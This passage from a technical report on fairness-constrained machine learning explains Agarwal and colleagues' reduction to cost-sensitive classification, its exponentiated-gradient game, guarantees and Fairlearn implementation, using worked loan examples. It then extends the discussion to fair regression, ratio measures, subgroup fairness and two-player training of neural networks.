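| Law students | 90.1% | 89.9% | 89.1% |

On Adult, this improves on the near-constant classifiers that SearchFair found, but the tasks differ. The network had 90 input features, whereas Lohaus and colleagues kept nine attributes, and the ratio still allowed some disparity. Adding a second fairness constraint at 0.8 reduced accuracy on Adult to 75.7%, about the same as the constant classifier. The law data are a weak test because the constant classifier is already so accurate.

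Strict limits were also easier to control than penalties. On the law data, tightening the limit reduced the disparity, but increasing the penalty did not always do so. The tighter surrogates take longer to train and do not guarantee a global optimum. On a laptop, one training run on Adult averaged 380 minutes with the rounded ramp, 217 with the sigmoid and 149 with the covariance constraint.

### Surrogates in use in 2026

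Some recent methods still constrain average scores. *First-Order Softmax Weighted Switching Gradient Method for Distributed Stochastic Minimax Optimization* (2026) limits the gap between the groups' average network outputs to 0.05 on Adult. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) builds fairness constraints on average outputs into a neural network and guarantees that its predictions satisfy them. It treats the requirement of equal shares of positive decisions across groups as a separate, non-convex problem.

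Convex surrogates also serve as test problems for optimisation algorithms. *Accelerated Prox-Level Methods for Unknown Piecewise-Smooth Optimization II* (2026) requires the acceptance rates on COMPAS to stay within a fixed factor of each other, and replaces each acceptance with log₄(1 + e^f). This function equals ½ at the decision boundary but has no upper limit, so an extreme score can again outweigh many decisions. *Online Augmented Plug-in Inference for Multi-group Fair Prediction* (2026) penalises differences in average scores and notes that a smaller penalty does not guarantee a smaller disparity. Its theorems therefore cover only the scores, and the paper measures the disparity in decisions separately.

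## The reduction to cost-sensitive classification

Agarwal and colleagues' method keeps the exact count of decisions in the constraint instead of replacing it with a surrogate. It searches for a distribution Q over the classifiers in H, because error and group rates are linear in the weights of such a mixture. To find Q, it runs an ordinary learning algorithm many times on the same examples, weighting them differently each time. The learning algorithm needs no information about the groups or the fairness measure. Agarwal and colleagues call this a reduction because it turns fair classification into a series of cost-sensitive classification problems.

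### Which measures fit

The method handles any constraint that is a linear inequality in conditional averages of the form

μⱼ(h) = E[gⱼ(X, A, Y, h(X)) | Eⱼ]

The function gⱼ takes values between 0 and 1 and may depend on the prediction. The event Eⱼ selects the people to average over, and it must not depend on h. For demographic parity, gⱼ is the prediction itself. One event selects each group a, giving the group's approval rate μₐ, and another selects everyone, giving the overall rate μ. Each group then contributes two constraints:

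- μₐ(h) − μ(h) ≤ ε
- μ(h) − μₐ(h) ≤ ε

With two groups, there are four constraints. Equalized odds applies the same constraints separately to people who repaid and people who defaulted, which makes eight. A lender may also combine several fairness measures, but the guarantees become vacuous if the measures contradict each other.

Each group's rate must be within ε of the overall rate, so the rates of two groups can differ by as much as 2ε. The gap can be that large when the groups are the same size. In the loan table, the smaller group makes up 20% of applicants, so its approval rate is four times as far from the overall rate as the larger group's is. A tolerance of 8 points therefore allows a gap of up to 10 points.

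Predictive parity does not fit the reduction because it conditions on an event that depends on h, so its rates are not linear in a mixture of classifiers. In the smaller group of the loan table, the high-only rule approves 70 people, of whom 60 repaid (85.7%), and approving everyone includes 200 people, of whom 100 repaid (50%). An even mixture of the two rules approves 135 people on average, of whom 80 repaid. Its repayment rate is 59.3%, whereas averaging the two rules' rates gives 67.9%. Calibration has the same problem because it averages over the people who receive a particular score.

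### A price on each violation

Let vₖ(Q) be the amount by which Q exceeds the limit in constraint k on the training data. It is negative if Q is within the limit. The method gives each constraint a multiplier λₖ ≥ 0 and forms the Lagrangian, which adds the priced violations to the training error:

L(Q, λ) = R̂(Q) + Σ λₖ vₖ(Q)

Suppose an opponent sets the multipliers to make L as large as possible. If Q meets every limit, the opponent can do no better than set all the multipliers to zero, and L equals the training error. If Q breaks a limit, the opponent can increase L without bound by raising that limit's multiplier. Minimising the worst case over λ is therefore the same as solving the constrained problem.

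Agarwal and colleagues cap the sum of the multipliers at a number Λ, so that a violation v adds at most Λv to L. (They call the cap B, but this report already uses B for the sampling margin.) L is linear in Q and in λ, and both now range over bounded convex sets, so minimising over Q first gives the same value as maximising over λ first. L therefore has a saddle point, a pair (Q, λ) at which changing Q alone cannot lower L and changing λ alone cannot raise it.

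This is the equilibrium of a two-player game. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco, 2026) calls the players a learner and an auditor. The learner chooses Q to minimise L, and the auditor chooses the multipliers to maximise it.

### From multipliers to example weights

When the multipliers are fixed, L is linear in Q, so some single classifier minimises it. The learner finds that classifier by solving a cost-sensitive problem. Let λₐ be the multiplier on group a's first constraint minus the multiplier on its second, and let pₐ be the group's share of the examples. For demographic parity, the costs for an applicant in group A are:

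- refusing: 1 if the applicant repaid, otherwise 0
- approving: (1 if the applicant defaulted, otherwise 0) + λ_A/p_A − Σλₐ

We divide by p_A because one approval changes a small group's average more than a large group's. The last term, a sum over all groups, appears because every approval also raises the overall rate.

Suppose two groups make up 80% and 20% of the data, and their λ values are +0.1 for the larger group and −0.1 for the smaller, which sum to zero. The cost of approving then rises by 0.1/0.8 = 0.125 in the larger group and falls by 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 in the smaller. A learner that accepts weighted examples can use the lower-cost decision as each example's training label and the difference between the costs of the two decisions as its weight.

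| Example | Cost of refusing | Cost of approving | Training label | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group, repaid | 1 | 0.125 | Approve | 0.875 |
| Larger group, defaulted | 0 | 1.125 | Refuse | 1.125 |
| Smaller group, repaid | 1 | −0.5 | Approve | 1.5 |
| Smaller group, defaulted | 0 | 0.5 | Refuse | 0.5 |

On the loan table, these weights don't yet change the outcome, and the learner still approves only high scores. Approving the middle band too added 40 mistakes before weighting, and it now adds 35 to the weighted cost.

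Larger multipliers change the training labels. With λ = +0.3 and −0.3, the cost of approving falls by 1.5 in the smaller group. For a defaulter in that group, approving costs 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and refusing costs 0, so the example enters training with the label "approve" and a weight of 0.5. Any reduction above 1 flips a defaulter's label, and any increase above 1 flips the label of someone who repaid.

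For equalized odds, the adjustment also depends on whether the applicant repaid:

λ_(A,Y)/p_(A,Y) − Σ λ_(a,Y)/p_Y

Here p_(A,Y) is the share of examples with that group and label, p_Y is the share with that label, and the sum again covers the groups. Agarwal and colleagues point out that these adjustments include reweighing, the pre-processing method that gave the loan examples weights of 1.2, 0.8, 0.96 and 1.07. Those weights correspond to lowering the cost of approving by 0.2 throughout the smaller group and raising it by 0.04 or 0.07 in the larger. Reweighing therefore makes one fixed adjustment without checking whether it is large enough, and on the loan table it wasn't.

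### How the auditor sets the multipliers

The auditor uses an algorithm called exponentiated gradient. It keeps a running score θₖ for each constraint, starting at zero, and converts the scores into multipliers:

λₖ = Λ exp(θₖ) / (1 + Σ exp(θⱼ))

The learner then returns its best classifier hₜ for round t, and the auditor updates the scores with a learning rate η:

θₖ ← θₖ + η vₖ(hₜ)

A constraint that the classifier violates gets a higher multiplier, and one that it satisfies with slack gets a lower one. The 1 in the denominator lets the multipliers add up to less than Λ, so they can all approach zero if no constraint needs enforcing.

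With Λ = 2, η = 1 and a limit of 0.08 on the loan table, all four multipliers start at 2/5 = 0.4. They cancel in pairs, so the first round is ordinary ERM and gives the high-only rule. That rule approves 35% of the smaller group against 58% overall, a gap of 23 points, which is 15 points over the limit. In the second round, the multiplier against approving too few members of the smaller group rises to 0.49, and the one against approving too many falls to 0.31.

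With two groups, the multipliers always amount to a single charge c on the gap between the groups' approval rates. In the table of weights above, c was 0.1. Error plus charge is:

- 0.16 + 0.2875c for approving only high scores
- 0.20 + 0.2375c for approving high and middle scores
- 0.40 for approving everyone

The first rule has the lowest total cost until c reaches 0.80, the second from there to about 0.84, and the third above that. Neither the second nor the third is the solution by itself. The second rule, which approves high and middle scores, leaves a gap of 23.75 points, so the auditor raises the charge. The third approves everyone and leaves no gap, so the auditor lowers the charge again. The learner can alternate between the two rules indefinitely.

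The average of the classifiers converges, however, so the method returns that average, with equal weight on each round. Here it approaches a mixture that uses the high-and-middle rule 42% of the time and approves everyone 58% of the time. This mixture has a gap of 10 points, which the tolerance allows, and an error of 31.6%. Among the single rules worth considering, only approving everyone meets the tolerance, and its error is 40%.

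At a charge of 0.84, the adjustments are +1.05 in the larger group and −4.21 in the smaller. The training labels then depend only on the group. Everyone in the larger group is labelled "refuse", including those who repaid, and everyone in the smaller group is labelled "approve". The constraint reduces accuracy so much because none of the four rules can tell the groups apart.

### When to stop

After each round, the algorithm measures how far the averages are from an equilibrium. It computes how much the auditor could gain by responding to the average classifier, and how much the learner could gain by responding to the average multipliers. The auditor's best response is to put all of Λ on the most violated constraint, or to set every multiplier to zero if none is violated. Finding the learner's best response requires another run of the learning algorithm. The algorithm stops when the larger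 of the two gains, νₜ, is at most a chosen ν.

A short argument shows what this achieves. Let Q̂ be the output, let v be its largest violation on the training data (zero if there is none), and let Q be any mixture that meets every limit. Then

R̂(Q̂) + Λv ≤ R̂(Q) + 2ν

The left side is the value of L when the auditor plays its best response to Q̂, which is at most ν above the value of L at the averages. That value is at most ν above the value of L if the learner switched to Q. Since Q violates no constraints, this last value is at most Q's training error.

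The inequality implies that the training error of Q̂ is within 2ν of the best possible. It also implies that the violation is at most (1 + 2ν)/Λ, because two error rates can't differ by more than 1.

The second bound can be very loose. With Λ = 2 and ν = 0.01, it permits a violation of 51 points. A tighter bound holds when the cap Λ exceeds λ*, the total of the multipliers at an uncapped equilibrium. A violation of v can then lower the error by at most λ*v, so v is at most 2ν/(Λ − λ*). On the loan table, λ* is about 1.05, and the bound falls to 2.1 points. A lender doesn't know λ* beforehand, but it can measure the training violation directly once the algorithm stops.

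### How many rounds it takes

Let N be the number of constraints and ρ the largest distance, in either direction, between a limit and the rate it applies to, over all classifiers in H. Agarwal and colleagues prove that

νₜ ≤ Λ ln(N + 1)/(ηt) + ηρ²Λ

The first term shrinks as the rounds accumulate. The second doesn't depend on t and comes from the size of the auditor's steps, so a small ν requires a small η. With η = ν/(2ρ²Λ), the algorithm stops after at most

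4ρ²Λ² ln(N + 1)/ν²

rounds. The number of constraints hardly matters, since going from four to eight adds 37%. The cap and the target matter much more. On the loan table ρ is 0.31, so with Λ = 2 and ν = 0.01 the bound is about 25,000 rounds. Raising Λ to 100 increases it to 62 million.

In practice, the method usually stops sooner. In *demo exponentiated gradient reduction sklearn.ipynb*, a demonstration for IBM's AIF360 toolkit, the algorithm stopped after 29 calls to the base learner. The Alan Turing Institute's *Exponentiated Gradient Reduction* notes that convergence can still be slow and sensitive to the learning rate and tolerance, and that repeated retraining takes a lot of computation for large datasets and complex models.

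### What carries over to new applicants

Agarwal and colleagues combine the optimisation result with a sampling margin like that in Donini and colleagues' theorem. For an average over m examples, the margin is

B(δ, m) = 2 Rad(H, m) + 2/√m + √(ln(2/δ)/(2m))

Rad(H, m) is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the classifiers in H can fit m random labels. Let n be the number of examples and nₐ the number in group a. The lender widens the limit for group a to ε̂ₐ = ε + B(δ, nₐ) + B(δ, n). For demographic parity with two groups, the output then satisfies all of the following with probability at least 1 − 4δ:

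- R(Q̂) ≤ R(Q*) + 2B(δ, n) + 2ν
- |μₐ(Q̂) − μ(Q̂)| ≤ ε + 2[B(δ, nₐ) + B(δ, n)] + (1 + 2ν)/Λ for each group a

Q* is the most accurate randomised classifier that meets the tolerance in the population. The excess has three sources:

| Source | Effect on error | Effect on fairness | How to reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 2B(δ, n) | 2[B(δ, nₐ) + B(δ, n)] | More data |
| Cap on the multipliers | None | 1/Λ | Higher cap, more rounds |
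| Stopping early | 2ν | 2ν/Λ | More rounds |

For most hypothesis classes, B shrinks as 1/√n. If the lender lowers ν and raises Λ at matching rates, all three sources shrink together, but the bound on the number of rounds grows as n².

Sampling error dominates in small datasets. With 1,000 loans, 200 of them in the smaller group, and δ = 0.05, the margins are at least 0.11 and 0.24 even if Rad(H, m) is zero. The guarantee then allows the smaller group's approval rate to differ from the overall rate by ε plus 69 percentage points, and it holds with a probability of only 80%. A hundred times as much data would reduce the 69 points to 7. The guarantee is therefore useful mainly for large datasets and simple hypothesis classes.

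### The 2018 experiments

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on four datasets, using 75% of each for training and the rest for testing.

| Dataset | Examples | Prediction | Protected attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,842 | Income above $50,000 | Gender, or gender and race together |
| COMPAS | 7,918 | Reoffending | Race |
| Law school | 20,649 | Passing the bar exam | Race |
| Dutch census | 60,420 | Prestigious occupation | Gender |

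Agarwal and colleagues used logistic regression and gradient-boosted decision trees as base learners. For each, they tried tolerances from 0.001 to 0.1 and enforced either demographic parity or equalized odds. They compared the results with unconstrained training and with Hardt and colleagues' post-processing. For demographic parity, they also compared them with reweighing and relabelling. Relabelling changes the labels of training examples near the decision boundary and then retrains the model. Every method could use the protected attribute as a feature.

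On test data, the reduction matched or beat the other methods up to statistical uncertainty. Most methods removed much of the disparity with little loss of accuracy, although error rose noticeably on the Dutch data. Relabelling often produced classifiers that were worse than an available alternative on both error and disparity. Reweighing gave efficient trade-offs but often left a substantial disparity. Post-processing made the disparity indistinguishable from zero, but sometimes had a higher error than the reduction at a similar disparity.

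Cruz and Hardt's larger comparison did not confirm the reduction's advantage over post-processing. However, the reduction doesn't need to know each new applicant's group, and it works with measures that Hardt and colleagues' correction doesn't cover.

### Grid search for a single classifier

A lender that wants one deterministic classifier can use grid search, the second reduction in the paper. Every classifier in the equilibrium mixture is a best response to the equilibrium multipliers. Grid search trains one classifier for each setting of the multipliers in a chosen range, without solving the game, and the lender chooses among the results.

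With two groups and demographic parity, grid search covers a single number. The adjustments to the cost of approving always average to zero over the examples, so in the loan data, raising the cost by 1 in the larger group means lowering it by 4 in the smaller. Equalized odds needs two numbers, one for people who repaid and one for people who defaulted. With the four combinations of gender and race in Adult, demographic parity needs three numbers and equalized odds needs six, which Agarwal and colleagues considered too much computation for grid search. On the other datasets, grid search sometimes failed to reach the lowest disparities on the training data, but its test results were very close to those of the full method.

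Grid search can't return a trade-off that exists only as a mixture of classifiers. On the loan table, it can return only three trade-offs, with errors of 16%, 20% and 40% and gaps of 28.75, 23.75 and 0 points respectively. It finds the second only if one of its multipliers puts the charge between 0.80 and 0.84. Richer classes usually contain many classifiers with intermediate disparities, which probably explains why grid search did better in the experiments than it would here.

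### When the learner is not exact

The proofs assume that the learning algorithm always finds the classifier in H with the lowest weighted error. This is NP-hard for halfspaces. Logistic regression minimises the weighted logistic loss instead, and gradient boosting also uses a surrogate loss. Agarwal and colleagues used these two learners in their experiments, so their theorems don't cover the results. They attribute the method's strong results on training data to the fact that it finds the best trade-offs exactly, but this is true only with an exact learner.

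If the learner's classifier always comes within τ of the lowest possible value of L, the convergence proof still works with τ added to the bound on νₜ. This adds 2τ to the error, which is harmless if τ is small. But logistic regression has no useful general bound on τ, and τ can be large on hard data.

An inexact learner also makes the stopping rule unreliable. The rule runs the learner on the average multipliers to check whether any classifier would do better than the current mixture. If the learner misses the better classifier, the computed gap is too small, and the algorithm can stop and report an equilibrium it hasn't reached. A lender can check the disparity on the training data by counting decisions, but it can't determine this way whether a more accurate fair classifier exists.

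The problem is milder when the model is flexible and the data plentiful. If logistic regression can represent the true probabilities in the weighted data, it approves exactly those applicants for whom approval has a lower expected cost than rejection, which is the best response. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) extends this idea to more than two classes by training the learner on a calibrated loss, a surrogate whose minimiser makes the same decisions as the optimal cost-sensitive classifier for the current multipliers. This equivalence holds for the best possible score function, so a restricted model or a small sample can still produce a worse classifier.

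### Whether decisions should be random

The mixture for the loan table approves every applicant with a high or middle score and 58% of those with a low score. A refused applicant with a low score could apply again. If the lender made a fresh draw each time, 93% of applicants with a low score would be approved within three attempts, and the approval rates would no longer be those the lender had trained for. Wu, Chen and Liu (2022), in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, raise the same objection to randomised classifiers in general, noting that one that is right 99% of the time on each case will probably make a mistake within a few hundred attempts. They also consider it intuitively unfair that the same person can receive different decisions.

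But randomisation can make a fair classifier more accurate. Fairlearn's *Mitigations*, part of the documentation of a Python package that implements the reduction, states that many fairness definitions can't be satisfied without randomness. A deterministic classifier can usually satisfy them, if only by approving everyone, but it can be much less accurate. In an example from *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (2024), the only deterministic classifiers with demographic parity are the two constant ones, which each have an error of 1/2, while a randomised classifier has an error of 3/8.

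A deterministic classifier can be arbitrary as well. Several classifiers may be equally accurate and fair overall but disagree about particular people, so a person's outcome depends on which one the lender happened to train. *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2023) finds that group fairness methods can increase this disagreement. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) discusses later work arguing that the increase is avoidable, because combining several models can often reduce disagreement while maintaining fairness. Replacing a mixture with one of its members leaves this arbitrariness in place and makes it harder to see.

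Another option is to convert the mixture into a fixed rule. Cotter, Gupta and Narasimhan (2019), in *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic*, studied how closely a deterministic classifier can imitate a randomised one. One of their constructions uses a hash function, which turns an applicant's record into a number that looks random but is always the same for that record. The lender approves the applicant if the mixture's probability of approval is at least that number. Anyone who applies again with the same record gets the same decision, and the overall rates stay close to those of the mixture if the records are varied enough. The records in the loan table are not varied enough because their only feature is the credit band, so all 260 people with low scores would get the same number and the same decision.

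Wu, Chen and Liu prove that hashing can make decisions for similar people almost as inconsistent as coin flips would. If two applicants each have a probability of approval near one half, they receive different decisions about half the time, even when their records are nearly identical.

Drawing one random threshold and using it for everyone avoids that. The same person always gets the same answer, and people with similar probabilities usually do too. But the group rates are then right only on average over the possible thresholds. In the loan example, a threshold below 0.58 approves everyone and a higher one approves only high and middle scores, so the gap is either 0 or 23.75 points rather than the intended 10. Wu, Chen and Liu's method is a compromise between the two. It uses a hash function that tends to give similar people the same threshold, and it approximately preserves both the overall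 rates and the similar treatment. Someone has to choose a suitable measure of similarity between people.

The objection about repeated attempts is the easiest for a lender to answer, because the lender can make one random draw per applicant and keep the result on file. The remaining objection is that two people with identical records can receive different decisions. This happens under any rule that approves only part of a group of indistinguishable applicants, and avoiding it in the loan table means making many more mistakes or accepting a larger disparity.

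### The method in Fairlearn

According to Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *BiMi Sheets*, both Fairlearn and AIF360 include the reduction. Fairlearn's most recent version, 0.14.0, came out on 7 June 2026, as piwheels' *fairlearn* records. Its `ExponentiatedGradient` class accepts any base learner that can train on weighted examples. Two settings control fairness, and they are easy to confuse:

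- `difference_bound`, which belongs to the constraint, is the tolerance for each group's departure from the overall rate.
- `eps`, which belongs to the algorithm, now only sets the cap on the multipliers. The default is 0.01.

Fairlearn's *exponentiated_gradient.py* sets the cap Λ to 1/`eps`, which is 100 at the default `eps` of 0.01. With an exact learner that reached its target, the general bound would allow an excess of about 1 percentage point. If `difference_bound` is also 0.01, each group's rate on the training data can be about 2 points from the overall rate, and the rates of two groups of equal size can be about 4 points apart.

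A lender can instead limit the ratio of each group's rate to the overall rate. As Fairlearn's *Mitigation* explains, this doesn't directly bound the ratio between two groups' rates. A `ratio_bound` of 0.8 allows one group's rate to be 80% of the overall rate and another's to be 125%, so the first may be only 64% of the second. To ensure a ratio of at least 80% between groups, the lender has to set the bound to about 0.894, the square root of 0.8, and allow no additional slack.

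By default, Fairlearn runs for at most 50 rounds, far fewer than the theorem's bound. This is workable because, after each round from the second onwards, the code also solves a linear program to find the best mixture of all the classifiers trained so far. It then keeps either this mixture or the plain average, whichever is closer to an equilibrium. On the loan table, the linear program would find the 42-to-58 mixture as soon as the learner had produced both of the rules it needs, while the plain average would take more rounds to get there. The learning rate starts at 2/Λ and shrinks when progress is slow. The default ν is proportional to the statistical uncertainty in the first classifier's error rate, so the algorithm doesn't optimise more precisely than the data can support. If the algorithm reaches 50 rounds first, it returns the best mixture it has found, which may not meet the target.

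The class randomises its predictions. It approves each applicant with a probability equal to the total weight of the classifiers that would approve them. Repeating the call can therefore change the decision, unless the lender fixes the random seed. The weights are available, so an auditor can compute anyone's exact probability of approval.

By default, Fairlearn's `GridSearch` class tries ten multipliers between −2 and 2 and returns the classifier with the lowest weighted sum of error and constraint violation, with equal weight on each. If the violation is the largest departure from the overall rate, the first two rules in the loan table tie at 0.195, from (0.16 + 0.23)/2 and (0.20 + 0.19)/2, and approving everyone scores slightly worse at 0.20. This selection doesn't enforce a tolerance, so a lender with a fixed limit on the violation should examine all the candidates itself.

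According to Fairlearn's guide, the reductions did not support more than two classes. Boubekraoui and colleagues extended them to multi-class problems by requiring equal rates for every possible prediction, and their version can enforce demographic parity and equalized odds together. They compared it with six other methods on seven multi-class and three binary datasets, and reported fairness improvements of up to 92%.

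## Constrained learning for other measures, many subgroups and neural networks

The reduction to cost-sensitive classification covers yes-or-no predictions, a few groups, and rates that are linear in a mixture of classifiers. It also needs a learning algorithm that reliably finds the best classifier for each set of weights. Researchers have extended the game between learner and auditor beyond each of these limits, usually by giving up part of the guarantee or using much more computation.

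### Predicting a number

Many lenders want a risk score rather than a decision, because a loan officer makes the final choice. Agarwal, Dudík and Wu (2019), in *Fair Regression*, extended the reduction to predictions f(X) between 0 and 1. Demographic parity then has to hold at every cut-off z:

|P[f(X) ≥ z | A = a] − P[f(X) ≥ z]| ≤ ε for every group a and every z from 0 to 1

Each group's approval rate will be within ε of the overall rate, whatever cut-off the officer later uses. But there are infinitely many cut-offs, so the auditor cannot keep a multiplier for each.

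The method therefore rounds every prediction down to a grid of N equally spaced values. Only N cut-offs then matter, which leaves 2N constraints for each group. If the loss never changes faster than the prediction does, the rounding adds at most 1/N to the lowest achievable loss and does not increase the disparity.

A prediction on the grid amounts to a series of yes-or-no answers about whether f(X) is at least 1/N, at least 2/N, and so on. The learner receives N copies of each example, one for each cut-off z. The cost of answering "yes" is N times the change in loss as the prediction moves from half a step below z to half a step above it. For the loss (f(X) − Y)²/2, this cost is z − Y, except at the top of the grid. With N = 4, an applicant whose true value is 0.5 has a cost of −0.25 at the cut-off 0.25, 0 at 0.5 and 0.25 at 0.75. Predicting at least 0.25 therefore lowers the learner's total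 cost, while going on to reach 0.75 raises it. As in classification, the auditor's multipliers then raise or lower the costs for each group, but here they do so separately at each cut-off.

For most classes, the excess loss and the excess disparity still shrink roughly as one over the square root of the number of examples. However, this version needs much more computation, because it copies each training example once for every value in a grid. Agarwal and colleagues used 40 values, which turned 1,000 examples into 40,000, so they ran it only on small datasets. Their shortcut avoids the copies by finding the prediction with the lowest total cost for each example and fitting an ordinary regression to those targets. It has no guarantee, because the regression penalises distance from the target instead of the actual costs.

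Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on income in the Adult data, law students' grades and violent crime in American communities. It greatly reduced disparity with little increase in loss, although the trade-off was steeper for crime. It matched or beat the other methods everywhere except on Adult, where the original classification reduction produced slightly better scores even though it constrains only one cut-off. They attribute this to the shortcut.

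Their paper also covers bounded group loss, which requires the average loss in every group to stay below a ceiling. This measure needs no grid. If group a makes up a share pₐ of the examples and has multiplier λₐ, each example in the group gets a weight of 1 + λₐ/pₐ in ordinary weighted training. A multiplier of 0.1 on a group with a 20% share gives a weight of 1.5. The ceiling may be impossible to meet, whereas any constant prediction satisfies demographic parity. If the ceiling can't be met, the algorithm reports it, and the lender then knows that it needs more data or better features for some group.

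### Ratio measures

Predictive parity compares repayment rates among approved applicants, which are not linear in a mixture of classifiers. Zafar and colleagues had left constraints of this kind as an open problem. Celis, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Classification with Fairness Constraints*, solved it by fixing numerical limits on the rate in advance. For example, a requirement that at least 79% of a group's approved applicants repay is the same as

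0.21 × (number approved who repaid) − 0.79 × (number approved who defaulted) ≥ 0

The left side is linear. In the smaller group of the loan table, it equals 4.7 for the rule that approves only high scores and −58 for the rule that approves everyone. So an even mixture of the two rules gives the average of these values, −26.65.

A lender that wants similar rates across groups doesn't know where those rates should lie, so the method tries a series of intervals. Suppose the lowest group's rate must be at least 80% of the highest, and the lender accepts an error of 0.01. The method then solves 80 problems. The first requires every group's rate to lie between 0 and 0.0125, the second between 0.01 and 0.025, and so on up to the last, between 0.79 and 1. Every classifier that meets the 80% rule fits at least one interval, so the most accurate of the 80 solutions is at least as accurate as the most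 accurate classifier that meets the rule. It misses the rule by at most 0.01. Imposing two such measures together requires solving about 6,400 problems.

Celis and colleagues call this a meta-algorithm because the same steps work for many measures. It does not use a base learner. If the lender knew the true distribution, the best classifier for each interval would approve an applicant with features x when

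P[Y = 1 | x] − ½ + Σ λₐ ψₐ(x) > 0

For demographic parity, ψₐ(x) is P[A = a | x]/P[A = a], so it is large for applicants who probably belong to group a. The multipliers come from solving a convex problem and may be negative here. The result is a single deterministic classifier, but the proof does not account for ties. Everyone with a low score in the loan table has the same value of this sum, so a rule of this form must approve all of them or none, whereas the most accurate solution within a 10-point tolerance approves 58% of them.

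The lender has to estimate the distribution, for example by logistic regression, and errors in the estimate weaken the guarantees. The excess error is at most twice the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the estimated and true distributions assign to any event. The fairness guarantee weakens by twice the largest error in any group's rate, taken over all possible classifiers. For predictive parity, these include classifiers that approve only a single type of applicant, whose rate is that type's probability of repaying. A badly wrong estimate for even one rare type therefore makes the fairness guarantee useless.

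### Fairness across many subgroups

A classifier can treat every protected group equally and still be very unfair to people who belong to two of them. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) call this fairness gerrymandering in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*. In their example, a population is split evenly by race and by sex, and a classifier accepts all the black men and white women but none of the black women or white men. It therefore accepts half of each race and half of each sex.

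Their remedy is to constrain a whole class G of subgroups. Each member g of G is a rule that uses the protected attributes to decide who belongs to the subgroup. For demographic parity, every g in G must satisfy

P[g(X) = 1] × |P[h(X) = 1 | g(X) = 1] − P[h(X) = 1]| ≤ ε

In the example, black women make up 25% of the population and their acceptance rate is 50 points below average, so the violation is 12.5 points. The violation is weighted by subgroup size because nobody can reliably estimate rates for tiny subgroups, but this weighting leaves those subgroups almost unprotected.

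G cannot contain every possible subgroup, because any imperfect classifier is unfair to the set of people it misclassifies. If G has a finite VC dimension, the sampling margin for all its subgroups together still shrinks as the data grow. The difficulty is computational, because d yes-or-no attributes give at least 2ᵈ combinations, and linear rules on real-valued attributes define infinitely many subgroups.

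Even auditing a finished classifier is hard. Suppose it accepts half of all applicants. If some subgroup has an unusual acceptance rate, membership of that subgroup predicts the classifier's decisions better than guessing. In the race and sex example, predicting "refused" for black women and "accepted" for everyone else is right 75% of the time. Conversely, any rule in G that predicts the decisions better than guessing identifies a subgroup with an unusual rate. Auditing is therefore equivalent to weak agnostic learning, as Kearns and colleagues proved. This is the task of finding a rule that predicts better than guessing whenever the class contains one that does so by a clear margin. Under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can always do this for halfspaces, or even for simple combinations of attributes.

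This goes further than Woodworth and colleagues' theorem, which concerns training a fair classifier rather than checking one. But the equivalence holds separately for each distribution, so if logistic regression or boosting can learn to predict the classifier's decisions from the protected attributes on a given dataset, it can also audit the classifier on that dataset.

Training uses the same game as before, except that the auditor cannot update a multiplier for every subgroup, so it looks for the most violated constraint, sets that multiplier to the cap Λ and sets the rest to zero. For false positive rates, this search is a cost-sensitive problem. To find a subgroup with an unusually low rate, the auditor assigns each person who defaulted an inclusion cost equal to the classifier's probability of approving them minus the overall false positive rate. A learning algorithm that uses only the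 protected attributes picks the subgroup with the lowest total cost. Reversing the signs of the costs finds subgroups with unusually high rates.

Kearns and colleagues proved that one version of the game converges in polynomial time if both players have exact learning algorithms. The learner adds random noise to its costs in each round, which stops it from swinging between extremes. To come within ν of the optimum with probability at least 1 − δ, the proof uses

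4√n ln(2/δ)/ν⁴

rounds. For 1,994 examples, ν = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, that is about 105 million, and each round makes many calls to the learning algorithm.

The experiments therefore used fictitious play, in which each player responds to the average of the other's past choices. It needs one call per player per round, but is guaranteed to converge only in the limit. The data covered 1,994 American communities, and the task was to predict which 30% had the most violent crime. Subgroups were defined by linear rules on 18 attributes, most of them about race. Both players used linear regression in place of an exact learner.

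The runs swung strongly at first, but most had settled by about 8,000 rounds. The results ranged from an error of 21% with no measured unfairness to 12% with an unfairness of 0.025, whereas always predicting low crime has an error of 30%. An unfairness of 0.025 permits a 10-point difference in false positive rates if the subgroup's low-crime communities make up 25% of the data, and a 50-point difference if they make up 5%. All these results come from the training data. Unfairness was measured using linear regression, which can miss subgroups that a better auditor would find, so a measured value of zero doesn't rule out unfairness.

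*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites later experiments in which reweighting, post-processing and other standard methods often met the constraint for each attribute separately but substantially violated it for combinations of attributes.

### Surrogates for the model, true counts for the multipliers

Neural networks learn by following gradients, so they need a smooth surrogate for the constraints. If the surrogate replaces the true count in the Lagrangian, the solution satisfies the surrogate constraint instead of the real one.

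Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan (2018), in *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization*, noticed that only one of the players needs a gradient of the constraints. Updating the multipliers takes nothing more than the size of each violation, which the learner can find by counting. They therefore gave the two players different objectives:

- the model minimises λ₀ × loss + Σ λₖ × (surrogate violation of constraint k)
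- the multipliers maximise Σ λₖ × (true violation of constraint k)

All the λs, including λ₀, are non-negative and add up to 1. Each surrogate must be at least as large as the true violation. If the model meets every true constraint with room to spare, the best choice of multipliers puts all the weight on λ₀, and training then reduces only the loss. If the model violates a true constraint, the weight on that constraint grows, however loose the surrogate is. SearchFair similarly trains the model with a surrogate and uses the true violation to set its single λ.

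The two objectives no longer sum to zero, and finding a Nash equilibrium in a game of this kind is computationally hard in general. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is the best response to the other's. Cotter and colleagues therefore settle for a correlated equilibrium, a joint distribution over pairs of models and multipliers. The model player could not have done better on average with any single fixed model. The condition on the multiplier player is stricter, because it must not be able to gain by any rule of the form "whenever the choice was A, switch to B".

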